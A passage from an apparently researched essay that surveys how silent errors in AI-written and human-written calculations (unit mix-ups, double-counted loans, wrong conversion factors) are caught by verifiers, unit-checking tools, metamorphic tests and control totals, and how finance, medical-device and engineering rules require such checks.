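Agreement was least informative on the simpler questions, because the model often made the same mistake all eight times. If a model misinterprets the loan table in the earlier example, it may join the loans to the payments in every query and report a total of 500 each time. A verifier can detect that the query counts some loans more than once.

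Combining the two best verifiers helped because they made partly different mistakes (the correlation between their scores was 0.43). GPT-4o-mini's review of its own work was much less useful. Its revisions raised the accuracy of its queries from 45.1% to 46.8%, but its average confidence in the revised queries was 97%.

Richardson used all of the best signals to select queries, aiming for an error rate of no more than 30%. The system answered only 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were still wrong, though that is a large improvement on 55%. The same verifiers might let a firm use far more queries if a better model wrote them.

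The exception was a set of 69 questions that required grouping rows. GPT-4o scored 60.9% on these as a verifier, below the 65.1% for agreement between the query texts. With so few questions, the difference may be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to trust a verifier to catch errors in grouped totals. The main test also used the BIRD benchmark, whose reference queries contain many errors, so some queries counted as wrong may have been right.

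### AI models as spreadsheet reviewers

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave AI models the same kind of seeded-error test used in the experiments with human inspectors. Twenty models looked for 12 errors in a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer-chip factory. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and GPT-4o mini found two. The average was about eight, or 67%.

That is close to the 60% average for people, but the spreadsheets were different, and each model had only one attempt. Thorne also doesn't report how many correct cells the models flagged as errors. Many of the models spotted faulty formulas but missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. People had similar trouble with the faulty expense limit.

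A harder sheet, which classified triangles by the lengths of their sides, contained four errors. Models could earn one point for finding each error and another for fixing it, and the best score was three out of eight. No model noticed two of the errors, in which the formulas for the shortest and middle sides each returned the wrong variable.

These models are out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The repair tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* are more recent, but that benchmark scores the repaired file, so it does not measure how well a model reviews a sheet that may contain no errors. A fair test would mix correct and faulty spreadsheets and count both missed errors and false alarms.

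### Double programming in clinical trials

Statisticians who analyse drug trials often use double programming, in which two people write the same analysis separately from a written plan and software compares their results. If one reports an average fall in blood pressure of 8.2 and the other 7.9, they look for the reason before anyone uses either number.

There is little published evidence on how many errors a second programmer's independent version catches. Disagreements between the two versions would be easy to count, but the count would leave out every error that gave both programmers the same wrong result. To measure the miss rate, researchers would need trials with independently confirmed results, or with errors deliberately planted in the data and the plan.

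The older experiments suggest that double programming should catch most typing slips and wrong variables, because two people seldom make the same one, but that it is weaker against a misleading plan. Suppose patients had their blood pressure measured twice before treatment, and the plan doesn't define the "baseline" value to subtract. Both programmers may choose the second measurement when the doctors who designed the trial meant the average of the two, and comparing their matching results would not reveal the error.

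AI models make double programming cheaper, but they can make the two versions less independent. If both programmers ask the same model for code, both may get the same mistake and take their matching results as confirmation that the code is correct. Using models from different developers reduces this risk, and having one programmer write the analysis without AI should reduce it further. Neither measure fixes an ambiguous analysis plan, so someone who knows what the trial was meant to measure should read the plan before the programmers start.

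## Tests of automatic checks on units, totals and limits

A mechanical check applies a fixed rule, such as "never add metres to seconds" or "the total must match the accounts". A clever explanation for a wrong number doesn't affect the result, as it might with a reviewer or a second AI model. But the check finds only the errors its rule covers, and someone has to choose the rule and supply the right facts. Researchers have measured how well several of these checks work, though mostly on human-written code.

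### Units as part of the type

An ordinary type records that a value is a number with decimals. A unit-aware type also records its unit, as in `float<meters>` from *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026). The paper's type system builds on a similar feature of Microsoft's language F#. In a function from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), the programmer declares a mass in `float<kg>` and a velocity in `float<m/s>`, and the compiler works out that their product is in kg·m/s.

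A kidney program could declare weight as `float<kg>`. If other code then passed it a value of type `float<lb>`, the compiler would report an otherwise silent error before the program was used on any patient. To fix the error, the programmer would have to write out the conversion, 154 lb × 0.4536 kg/lb = 69.9 kg, in which the pounds cancel.

Unit checks protect a calculation only after someone has attached the unit. The hospital's file holds a bare 154, so the code that reads it has to declare the unit. If a model wrongly labels the number as kilograms, every later check passes.

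Fitted formulas also need extra work. The units in the Cockcroft–Gault equation don't cancel, so the constant 72 would have to carry the unit year·kg·dL·min/(mg·mL). A programmer could instead remove the units at the start of the function and attach mL/min to the result. This is simpler and still rejects a weight labelled in pounds, but it leaves the formula unchecked.

Few programmers use such types. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, found the C++ library boost::units in only 3 of 213 robotics systems. Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SA4U*, report that popular open-source drone software uses no unit libraries at all. Many such libraries exist. *The next 700 unit checkers*, a 2018 survey, selected 82 well-developed ones in 30 programming languages, though only 38 of the libraries had been updated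 in the previous two years. It attributes the low uptake to duplicated effort and the lack of a common standard. Adding labels by hand is also slow, since the programmers mentioned earlier needed over two minutes per variable. An AI model could add labels much faster, but someone would still have to check them.

### Finding mismatches in unlabelled code

Ore and colleagues built Phriky, a tool that checks units in code without unit labels. It works on programs for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework whose shared libraries have documented units. The researchers spent three or four days recording the units of 246 values from these libraries. Phriky starts from these units and follows them through each calculation. For example, multiplying metres by metres gives square metres, and taking the square root gives metres again. Phriky allows two values to be added, subtracted or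 compared only if their units match.

*Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, the download page of a later tool, shows a mistake that these rules catch. A programmer wanted the straight-line distance to a point x metres ahead and y metres to the side, √(x·x + y·y), but typed √(x·x + y + y), which adds metres to square metres. For x = 3 and y = 2, the faulty version still gives the correct 3.61 m, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, but for x = 3 and y = 5 it gives 4.36 m instead of 5.83 m.

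Phriky scanned 934,124 lines of code in under two hours on a laptop. Every unit was known in 46 of its reports, and 40 of those were correct. Only 64 of another 171 reports were correct. In these, part of the calculation had no known unit, often because of a bare constant such as 10,000. This lower accuracy is a serious weakness for finding conversion errors, because conversion factors usually appear in code as bare constants.

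A correct report means that the units conflict, but the conflict may not cause harm. In 33 of the 40 cases, the code had assigned different units to the same variable, which can be untidy but harmless. When ten robotics researchers each judged eight examples, they rated them problematic in 56% of judgments and possibly problematic in 34%. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues similarly warn in *Is it a Bug?* that unit mismatches in robot code are often intentional.

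*Phys*, by Kate, Ore and colleagues, describes a tool that also infers units from variable names. A variable called "linearSpeed" probably holds metres per second, so the tool gives that unit a high probability and combines it with evidence from the calculations. In one robot's code, it found a speed in metres per second where the wheel controller needed a rate of rotation. A wheel with a radius of 0.1 m must turn at 10 radians per second to move the robot at 1 m/s, but code with this error would set the rate to 1 radian per second. The wheel still turns in the right direction and the robot is only slow, so engineers tend to blame and adjust the controller.

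Phys made 210 correct reports and 36 false alarms in 90 files, compared with 118 and 3 for Phriky. Kate and colleagues chose 60 of the files because Phys had already flagged something in them, so the comparison favours Phys. Relying on variable names is also risky in AI-generated code, because a model may call a variable "weight_kg" but store pounds in it, which makes the name evidence for the wrong unit.

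### Metres and centimetres

Phys deliberately treats metres and centimetres as the same unit because both measure length. A tool that works this way also cannot distinguish pounds from kilograms.

A fault in the drone software ArduPilot shows what this misses. The program predicted the vertical distance to an obstacle by subtracting the distance the drone would travel from the current gap, but the gap was in centimetres and the speed in metres per second. If the obstacle is 1,000 cm away and the drone approaches at 2 m/s for three seconds, the remaining distance is 10 − 6 = 4 m, but the code calculates 1,000 − 6 = 994 cm, or 9.94 m. The drone could therefore pass too close to the obstacle without reacting.

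Taylor and colleagues designed SA4U to find such errors by storing the size of each unit along with its dimension. It records the size as an exponent of ten, 0 for a metre and −2 for a centimetre, so the subtraction fails the check. A pound would differ from a kilogram by log₁₀(0.4536), or −0.34. SA4U takes some units from the files that define a drone's messages and infers others from simulated flights. If a variable is always about 100 times the drone's known altitude in metres, it probably holds centimetres.

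SA4U found 14 new bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, which together have more than a million lines of code. Phys found none of the 14. Most of the bugs involved measurements from different reference points, such as an angle measured relative to a sensor instead of the drone's nose. Only two involved different units of the same dimension, and one of those was a GPS driver's failure to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) had already built PhysFrame, which checks for mismatched reference points in ROS projects.

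| Tool | Code behind the reports | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky, all units known | 213 systems | 40 | 6 |
| Phriky, some units unknown | Same 213 systems | 64 | 107 |
| Phys | 90 files | 210 | 36 |
| PhysFrame | 180 projects | 154 | 36 |
| SA4U | 5 files | 20 | 12 |

These numbers don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many unit errors the code contained. The closest estimate comes from a test in which SA4U found five of six known bugs, which is a very small sample. The tests also predate the widespread use of AI-generated code.

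### Checking the equations in AI-written simulations

Code can use consistent units and still solve the wrong equation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that reads the equations from an AI-written simulation file and compares them with a specification of the intended physics. The check found violations in 68% of GPT-6 Sol's files that ran.

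The researchers also compared the results of a subset of simulations with reference solutions:

| | More than 1% off | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Check found a violation | 56 | 7 |
| Check found none | 6 | 42 |

The check missed 6 of the 62 results that were more than 1% off (about 10%). Accepting every program that ran would have let all 62 through.

This low miss rate depends on having a correct specification. When the specification came from the model's own reading of the request, the check could carry a misreading into the repaired code. With uncorrected specifications, the check's feedback helped less than asking the model to check its own work. It helped more only as the researchers corrected the specifications.

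### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Someone can set a plausibility limit without knowing how the code works. Many hospital infusion pumps store limits for each drug and compare them with the rate a nurse enters. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit blocks the infusion.

In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) tested soft limits for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They first read the unit's 601 medication error reports from a two-year period and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate. It was clear how the error happened in 11 of these, including six decimal errors, such as 0.3 mL an hour instead of 0.03, and two mix-ups between the rates of different drugs. Nine of the 21 reports mentioned a failure to double-check the rate.

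The researchers then set each upper limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose and programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The 32 correct doses raised no alerts. The deliberate errors gave these results:

| Simulated error | Test cases | Alerts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the correct rate | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| 5 times the correct rate | 32 | 26 | 19% |
| Twice the correct rate | 32 | 12 | 63% |
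| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 | 76% |

Small errors passed because usual doses vary widely. In one test, the smaller baby needed 0.1 mL of fentanyl solution an hour, but the limit was 0.44 mL because some babies need 0.4 mL. A nurse could enter four times the correct rate without an alert. A lower limit would catch more of these errors but would also raise alarms for babies who need the higher dose.

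Recording the baby's weight in pounds could stop the pump's limit from catching an overdose. The limit is 2.2 micrograms per kilogram an hour, so the pump needs the baby's weight to apply it. Suppose the 1 kg baby should receive the highest usual rate, 0.4 mL an hour, but the records and the pump both list the weight as 2.2 kg. The calculated rate rises to 0.88 mL an hour, double the correct limit, but the pump's limit also rises, to 0.97 mL an hour. No alert sounds, because the dose and the limit are both calculated from the wrong weight. If only the records were wrong, the pump would give a warning.

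For an alert to prevent an error, the nurse also has to act on it. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits, which nurses can override, because some babies need unusually high doses. They note that earlier studies found high override rates. If nurses overrode half the alerts for doubled doses, the limits would stop 6 of the 32 errors instead of 12. Nurses can't override hard limits, and in other neonatal units these have blocked doses as high as 29 times the maximum. But a hard limit set too low can keep a patient from getting a dose they need.

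### Control totals and balances

A control total is a sum from an independent source that the output must match. If a lender's accounts show that it lent 300 in total, but a query for the same total returns 500, the query fails the check without anyone having to read its code.

But totals can also match because errors cancel out. Suppose loans 1, 2 and 3 are for 100, 100 and 200. A query that drops loan 1 and counts loan 2 twice still returns three rows totaling 400. To catch such errors, accountants sometimes also add up the loan numbers. This sum, called a hash total, has no meaning of its own, but here it would be 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 instead of 6.

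Energy and momentum are similar totals in physics. They stay constant in an isolated system, so a simulation of one has a fault if they drift. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), which tested AI-written scripts for the molecular simulator LAMMPS, finds that models can help write such checks faster but that an expert still has to choose the right ones. For example, a simulation that holds the temperature steady has to add and remove energy, so a test for constant energy would raise a false alarm.

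A balance may also hold perfectly when the answer is wrong, as it did for the methane in the graphene reactor. In the cantilever example, the support must push up as hard as the load pushes down. If the code mistakes a load of 1,000 pounds-force for 1,000 newtons, it will calculate a supporting force of 1,000 newtons, so the two forces will balance even though both are wrong.

### Known answers and metamorphic tests

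*FEM-Bench* lists several special cases with known answers that engineers use to check mechanics code. In a patch test, the program deforms a small block evenly, and every cell of the mesh should show the same strain. A convergence study repeats a calculation on finer and finer meshes to see whether the answer settles. Both test how well the program solves its equations. A convergence study would not catch a load in the wrong unit, because the cantilever's deflection would still settle at 1.59 mm.

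A test based on a worked example from a textbook can miss the same error. If the example gives the load as 4,448 newtons, the code returns the correct answer, 7.06 mm, because its formula is right. The fault appears only when the test starts with the original record of 1,000 pounds-force, as an end-to-end test would.

Where no answer is known, a metamorphic test checks how the output should change when the input does. In the Cockcroft–Gault equation, clearance is proportional to weight, so doubling the weight should double the result:

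| Code | Original weight | Doubled weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, weight in kilograms | 56.7 | 113.4 | 2 |
| Faulty, pounds used as kilograms | 124.8 | 249.5 | 2 |
| Faulty, brackets missing around 140 − age | 83.3 | 26.6 | 0.3 |

The test detects the missing brackets, even though 83.3 mL/min is a believable clearance. It doesn't detect the unit error because the factor of 2.2 cancels in the ratio, as the error in the graphene reactor's inlet speed did. Any other constant factor, including a missing 1,000, would also cancel.

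A different test can find the unit error if each record states its unit. The same man entered as 70 kg and as 154 lb should have almost the same clearance, but code that ignores the unit returns 56.7 and 124.8. For the loan query, adding another payment on loan B should leave the total lent unchanged, but the faulty query's total would rise from 500 to 700.

The hard part of these checks is finding relations that must be true. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that optimisation has unusually many, because mathematics guarantees them. For example, if the cheapest way to deliver at least 100 tonnes costs $5,000, delivering at least 110 tonnes by the same means cannot cost less, so an AI-written model that returns $4,800 for the larger delivery must be wrong. The paper also proves that such tests cannot detect certain errors.

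There is less evidence on how many errors such tests miss in practice. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied them to language tasks, which are very different from calculations. In about 27% of test groups, the original answer was wrong and the test did not detect it. Many of the other groups had correct answers, so the miss rate among wrong answers must have been higher than 27%.

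### Numbers too large for their type

The programming language determines whether some errors are silent. A common 32-bit whole-number type cannot hold values above about 2.1 billion. In Java, a larger result wraps around without an error message. If a program uses this type to add up $43 million in cents, the total should be 4.3 billion, but wraparound reduces it by 2³² (4,294,967,296) and the program returns 5,032,704 cents, or $50,327.04. C and C++ programs often do the same.

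Rust checks for this overflow in debug mode, the setting for development, and stops the program. Nogueira and colleagues counted the visible failures when models wrote code for the same problems in four languages. Two types varied especially widely:

| Language | Numeric overflow | Incorrect input processing |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 2,508 | 1,264 |
| Java | 220 | 1,045 |
| C | 145 | 36 |
| C++ | 62 | 69 |

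Models probably made many of the same mistakes in the other languages without triggering an error. Input functions in C and C++, for instance, often skip unexpected spaces and blank lines, so a program that misreads a file can produce a wrong number where a Java or Rust program would stop.

The programs differed between languages, so the gap of more than 2,000 overflows does not show how many silent errors occurred in the other languages. Rust also often uses whole numbers that cannot be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 counts as an overflow, while an ordinary Java integer correctly becomes −1.

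Developers usually build finished Rust programs in the faster release mode, which omits the overflow check by default. Unless they turn the check back on, an overflow bug that testing didn't trigger can cause silent errors.

### What a proof preserves

A successful type check proves only that the units in a program are consistent. A machine-checked proof can show that the code meets its specification for every permitted input. A proof attempt would fail on the steroid program that mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone, provided the specification gave the right factor for each drug.

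If the specification contains a wrong factor, such as 0.13 instead of 2.4 for fentanyl patches, code that uses the correct factor would fail the proof. Code that passed would underestimate the dose for every patient with a patch.

A person therefore still has to check the specification against the medical source. This can be easier than reading the code, because a specification may be a short table of factors while the program runs to hundreds of lines.

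### Four errors and the checks that catch them

The table applies each check to the three examples from the beginning and to the Moonwell price. It assumes that each check was set up correctly and does not contain the same mistake as the code. The Moonwell fault is the easiest to catch, because the code did not use one of its inputs and the result was almost 2,000 times too small. The two unit errors are much harder to catch, because most of the checks accept a result that is wrong by a modest constant factor.

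| Check | Kidney: 154 lb used as kg | Beam: 1,000 pounds-force used as newtons | Loans: 500 instead of 300 | Moonwell: $1.12 instead of about $2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-aware types | Catch, if the record's unit is labelled | Catch, if the load's unit is labelled | Miss: all the amounts are in the same currency | Catch: the result is in ether, not dollars |
| Dimension check | Miss: both units measure mass | Miss: both units measure force | Miss: every amount is money | Miss: ether and dollars are both money |
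| Plausibility limit | Miss: 124.8 is in the normal range | Miss: 1.59 mm is under the 5 mm limit | Miss: 500 is a believable total | Catch: the price falls by more than 99.9% |
| Control total or balance | Miss: the formula has no total to match | Miss: the supporting force has the same error | Catch: the accounts show 300 | Miss: a price is not a sum |
| Known answer | Catch only if the test starts with a record in pounds | Catch only if the test starts with pounds-force | Catch only if a test loan has several payments | Catch: multiplying the two known rates gives about $2,200 |
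| Metamorphic test: double an input | Miss: the clearance doubles as expected | Miss: the deflection doubles as expected | Miss: doubling the loans doubles the total | Catch: doubling the dollar price of ether changes nothing |
| Metamorphic test: make a change that should not matter | Catch: the same weight in kg and lb gives different results | Catch: the same load in both units gives different results | Catch: an extra payment changes the total lent | Miss: the fault makes the price too steady, not too variable |
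| Overflow check | Miss: the numbers are small | Miss: the numbers are small | Miss: the numbers are small | Miss: the price is too low, not too large to store |
| Machine-checked proof | Catch only if the specification covers the unit in the record | Catch only if the specification covers the unit of the load | Catch, if the specification counts each loan once | Catch, if the specification includes both rates |

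## What sector rules require

The law partly determines whether anyone has to run such checks. Regulators and standards bodies in finance, medicine and engineering all call for tests of important software, but they define "important" differently, and many small tools fall outside their definitions. Their documents set out what organisations should check, but they aren't evidence that organisations do so or that the checks find errors.

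### Bank models in the United States

For 15 years, the guidance letter SR 11-7 set out how US banks should test the models behind their prices, credit decisions and risk figures. Three federal regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates.

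Under the new guidance, independent experts should challenge each model, usually before its first use. They examine its design and compare its output with what later happens (outcomes analysis). An inventory of models helps the bank see which ones share data or assumptions.

Outcomes analysis could have exposed the halved volatility in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. In the simplified example above, losses should exceed the risk figure on one trading day in 20, which is 12 or 13 days in a 250-day year. With the figure halved, they would exceed it on about 51 days, and anyone counting would notice within a few months. But SR 11-7, which also called for validation, was already in place when JPMorgan lost its $6 billion.

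The regulators' definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets", as well as rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Whether something is a model therefore depends on the calculation, not the file type. A Value at Risk spreadsheet is a model, but a query that adds up loans or a script that converts euros to dollars is not. Many unit, scale-factor and aggregation errors occur in simple calculations like these. A loan total needs to be checked against a control total, and outcomes analysis would not help much because the total is not a forecast that later events could prove wrong.

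A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but it doesn't mention code that such systems write. The exclusion is most naturally read as covering only the AI system itself, so a pricing model written by Claude would still need validation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

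The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

### Wider rules in the UK and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles apply "regardless of technology" to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks should have their models validated by people independent of the developers, and keep an inventory that records each model's purpose, limitations and validation findings. They should also confirm that a model's code, including any applications that users built themselves, is accurate and auditable.

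In the UK, the PRA considers it good practice to test any calculator or user-built application that supports business decisions for "correct implementation and use", whether or not it counts as a model.

Article 16 of the EU's binding technical standards on IT risk in finance, published on EUR-Lex, requires firms to test and approve IT systems before use and to review their source code. The same duties apply, in proportion to the risk, to systems built by staff outside the IT department. The code reviews look for "vulnerabilities and anomalies", which suggests a focus on security, so they may miss errors such as a query that counts loans twice. The separate duty to test whether a system works as intended is more relevant to silent errors.

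Here is how I would apply the three sets of rules to some of the earlier examples, assuming that each applies to the bank:

| Tool | US guidance | UK principles | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at Risk spreadsheet | A model, so validate it and compare it with outcomes | A model, so have it independently reviewed | Test it before use |
| AI-written query that totals loans | Outside the guidance | Not a model, but test it and document the controls | Test it in proportion to the risk |
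| Short AI-written script that converts currencies | Outside the guidance | Not a model, but test it and document the controls | Test it in proportion to the risk |

The EU column is the least certain, because Article 16 does not mention spreadsheets or short scripts by name.

The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides the regulator showed to 21 firms in October 2025, gives some evidence of how well banks follow the UK principles. The PRA had found that some firms' inventories contradicted their own policies, for example by listing AI models as low in complexity when the policy set medium as the minimum. It also found firms' monitoring of AI models too infrequent, since a model that recalibrates itself can change a great deal in six months. In a letter on its priorities for 2026, the PRA told firms with shortcomings to prioritise fixing them.

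The slides don't say how many firms had these problems, and the problems involve AI models that banks use rather than code that AI writes. Still, if banks struggle to keep accurate lists of models that a regulator asks about, their records of short scripts are probably worse.

### When a dose calculator is a medical device

In the US, software for diagnosing or treating patients is normally a medical device, but Congress exempted some tools that advise clinicians. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a tool is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

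1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous readings from a glucose sensor.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

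A calculator that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take is a device, because its users are not professionals and the decision is urgent. A program that calculates kidney function and shows a doctor the possible doses of gabapentin could meet all four conditions for not being a device. If it gave a single dose, it would probably fail the third condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

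The FDA is also unlikely to enforce the rules for simple calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians routinely use, according to a step-by-step guide on its website. Cockcroft–Gault seems to fit that description. Tools that doctors build for themselves may go unregulated too. Under an earlier version of its policy, the FDA generally did not intend to regulate doctors who created apps solely for their own practice, including colleagues in the same group, according to an article in the National Law Review. A doctor could therefore have an AI model write a dose calculator and use it without FDA review.

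The fourth condition offers some protection. The FDA recommends that software identify its inputs and alert the user to missing or unexpected values. If the screen shows a slim man's weight as 154 kg, the doctor may spot the unit error. A wrong conversion factor for fentanyl in the code is much harder to see. The exemption therefore depends on a human checker, but the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

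According to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, makers of many minimal-risk medical software tools do not have to register them or submit them for review. As a result, there is no complete list to sample from, which makes it hard to find out how often these tools are wrong.

EU rules are stricter for the same kidney program. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a summary of the official guidance, explains that software counts as a device because of its stated purpose, not how it works. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that Rule 11 of the EU's device regulation covers software whose information clinicians use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess the manufacturer before it can sell the product.

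A hospital in the EU may build a device for its own patients without an outside assessment, but it must still meet the regulation's basic safety requirements, work under a quality management system, and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. A clinician's private spreadsheet has no general exemption from these rules, though it could break them without anyone noticing.

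### What makers of medical software have to test

Manufacturers of medical device software have to verify that it meets its specification and validate that it meets its users' needs. Most follow IEC 62304, an international standard published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The amended version has three safety classes, and the strictest covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. The manufacturer writes down the requirements (including inputs and outputs), assesses the risks, and tests the software against the requirements. In the two higher classes, it also has to verify the individual parts of the program.

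This process can catch all three families of errors if the specification is right. A requirement that weight be in kilograms gives the tester a reason to try a record in pounds, and if the requirements list the points for each risk factor, the tester can check the total. But the standard does not specify which cases to test or how many errors are acceptable, so a manufacturer could follow every step and still never test a record in pounds.

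IEC 62304 predates code-writing language models. It has a special category, software of unknown provenance, for ready-made software and for older software without adequate development records. Code that a model writes for a new device does not fit neatly into either group, and it is sensible to test it like any other new code. The FDA's guidance mentions using AI to produce recommendations but not to write programs.

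### Engineering models and unqualified tools

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation, though they use the words slightly differently. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standards, verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with the real world. The earlier program that used the wrong conductivity for a brick wall passes verification, because it correctly solves the equation for the wrong material.

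Validation can expose the error. ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer compares the gap between simulation and experiment with the combined uncertainty:

gap = simulated value − measured value

combined uncertainty = √(numerical² + input² + measurement²)

Suppose a test wall loses 80 watts per square metre and the simulation gives 8. With uncertainties of 3 watts from the inputs and 4 from the measurement, and negligible numerical uncertainty, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 watts, far too small to explain the 72-watt shortfall. Unit errors can show up the same way, but only if the test data has the same form as the data in the real job. An aggregation error, such as leaving out one of several loads, shows up only if the experiment includes that load.

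NASA's standard for models and simulations (NASA-STD-7009) is meant to help decision-makers judge how far to trust a result. Engineers rate the result's credibility on several factors, including verification, validation and the origin of the input data, and report the ratings with it. NASA developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Engineers had assessed the damage to the shuttle with a model that had never been tested for such a large piece of debris. A written requirement only helps if people follow it, and the Mars Climate Orbiter's contractor did not follow the one on units.

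Aviation's rule on software tools is the most useful one for AI-generated code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, a developer who automates a step with a tool must qualify the tool if nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it does the job reliably, with stronger evidence required when an error could do more harm. The standard dates from 2011 and does not mention language models, but the same reasoning applies to them easily. Engineers who review and test all the code that a model writes don't have to qualify the model. If a second model replaces their review, they have to qualify that model, which would be very hard because its answers vary from one run to the next.

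DO-178C does not cover a script that an engineer uses on the ground to estimate the load on a bracket. For buildings and bridges, the last safeguard is often the licensed engineer who signs and seals the design. In the US and Canada, engineers may generally seal only work that they prepared or supervised, and they are responsible for it however it was produced. This duty covers even the smallest beam script, so it is broader than any of the bank rules. But it does not require any particular test, and an engineer who trusts a deflection of 1.59 mm can sign in good faith.

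### Can the same rules handle more code?

Some regulators see little need for separate rules on AI. A letter from the UK authorities, reproduced by RegAlert, describes the principles for bank models as "technology-agnostic" and focused on outcomes. A good argument for this approach is that a reference value is just as useful for checking a formula from Claude as one from a human analyst. A rule that applied only to AI-written code would also be easy to avoid, because authorship is hard to prove, and it would not cover human errors such as the unit-conversion mistake that left the Gimli Glider short of fuel.

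Some firms suggested in discussions with the Bank of England that existing ways of managing model risk may not be sustainable as AI systems multiply, according to QA Financial. They meant AI systems in general, but validators face the same problem if each analyst produces ten times as many scripts.

Regulators' answer to limited review capacity is to concentrate on the tools that matter most, but this works badly when many small tools share a mistake. Suppose a bank has 1,000 AI-written scripts that each process $50,000 a month, and the same error makes each one overstate its result by 2%. Each script is off by only $1,000 a month, so none would be a priority for review, but together they are off by $1 million. The PRA similarly warns in its slides that the same AI modelling technique can pose a larger risk across many portfolios than in any one of them.

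I think the existing rules are adequate for a large pricing model or a commercial insulin calculator, where someone has the time and the duty to test the result. The volume objection is stronger for small tools, because AI makes them easy to produce and the rules often leave them to the user's judgement. Aviation's approach would close more of this gap than a new definition of "model", since the duty to check would depend on whether anyone had verified the output rather than on the program's size. But it would be expensive, and a bank that applied it to every currency conversion would soon give up. It would still need some way to decide which scripts can cause harm in combination.
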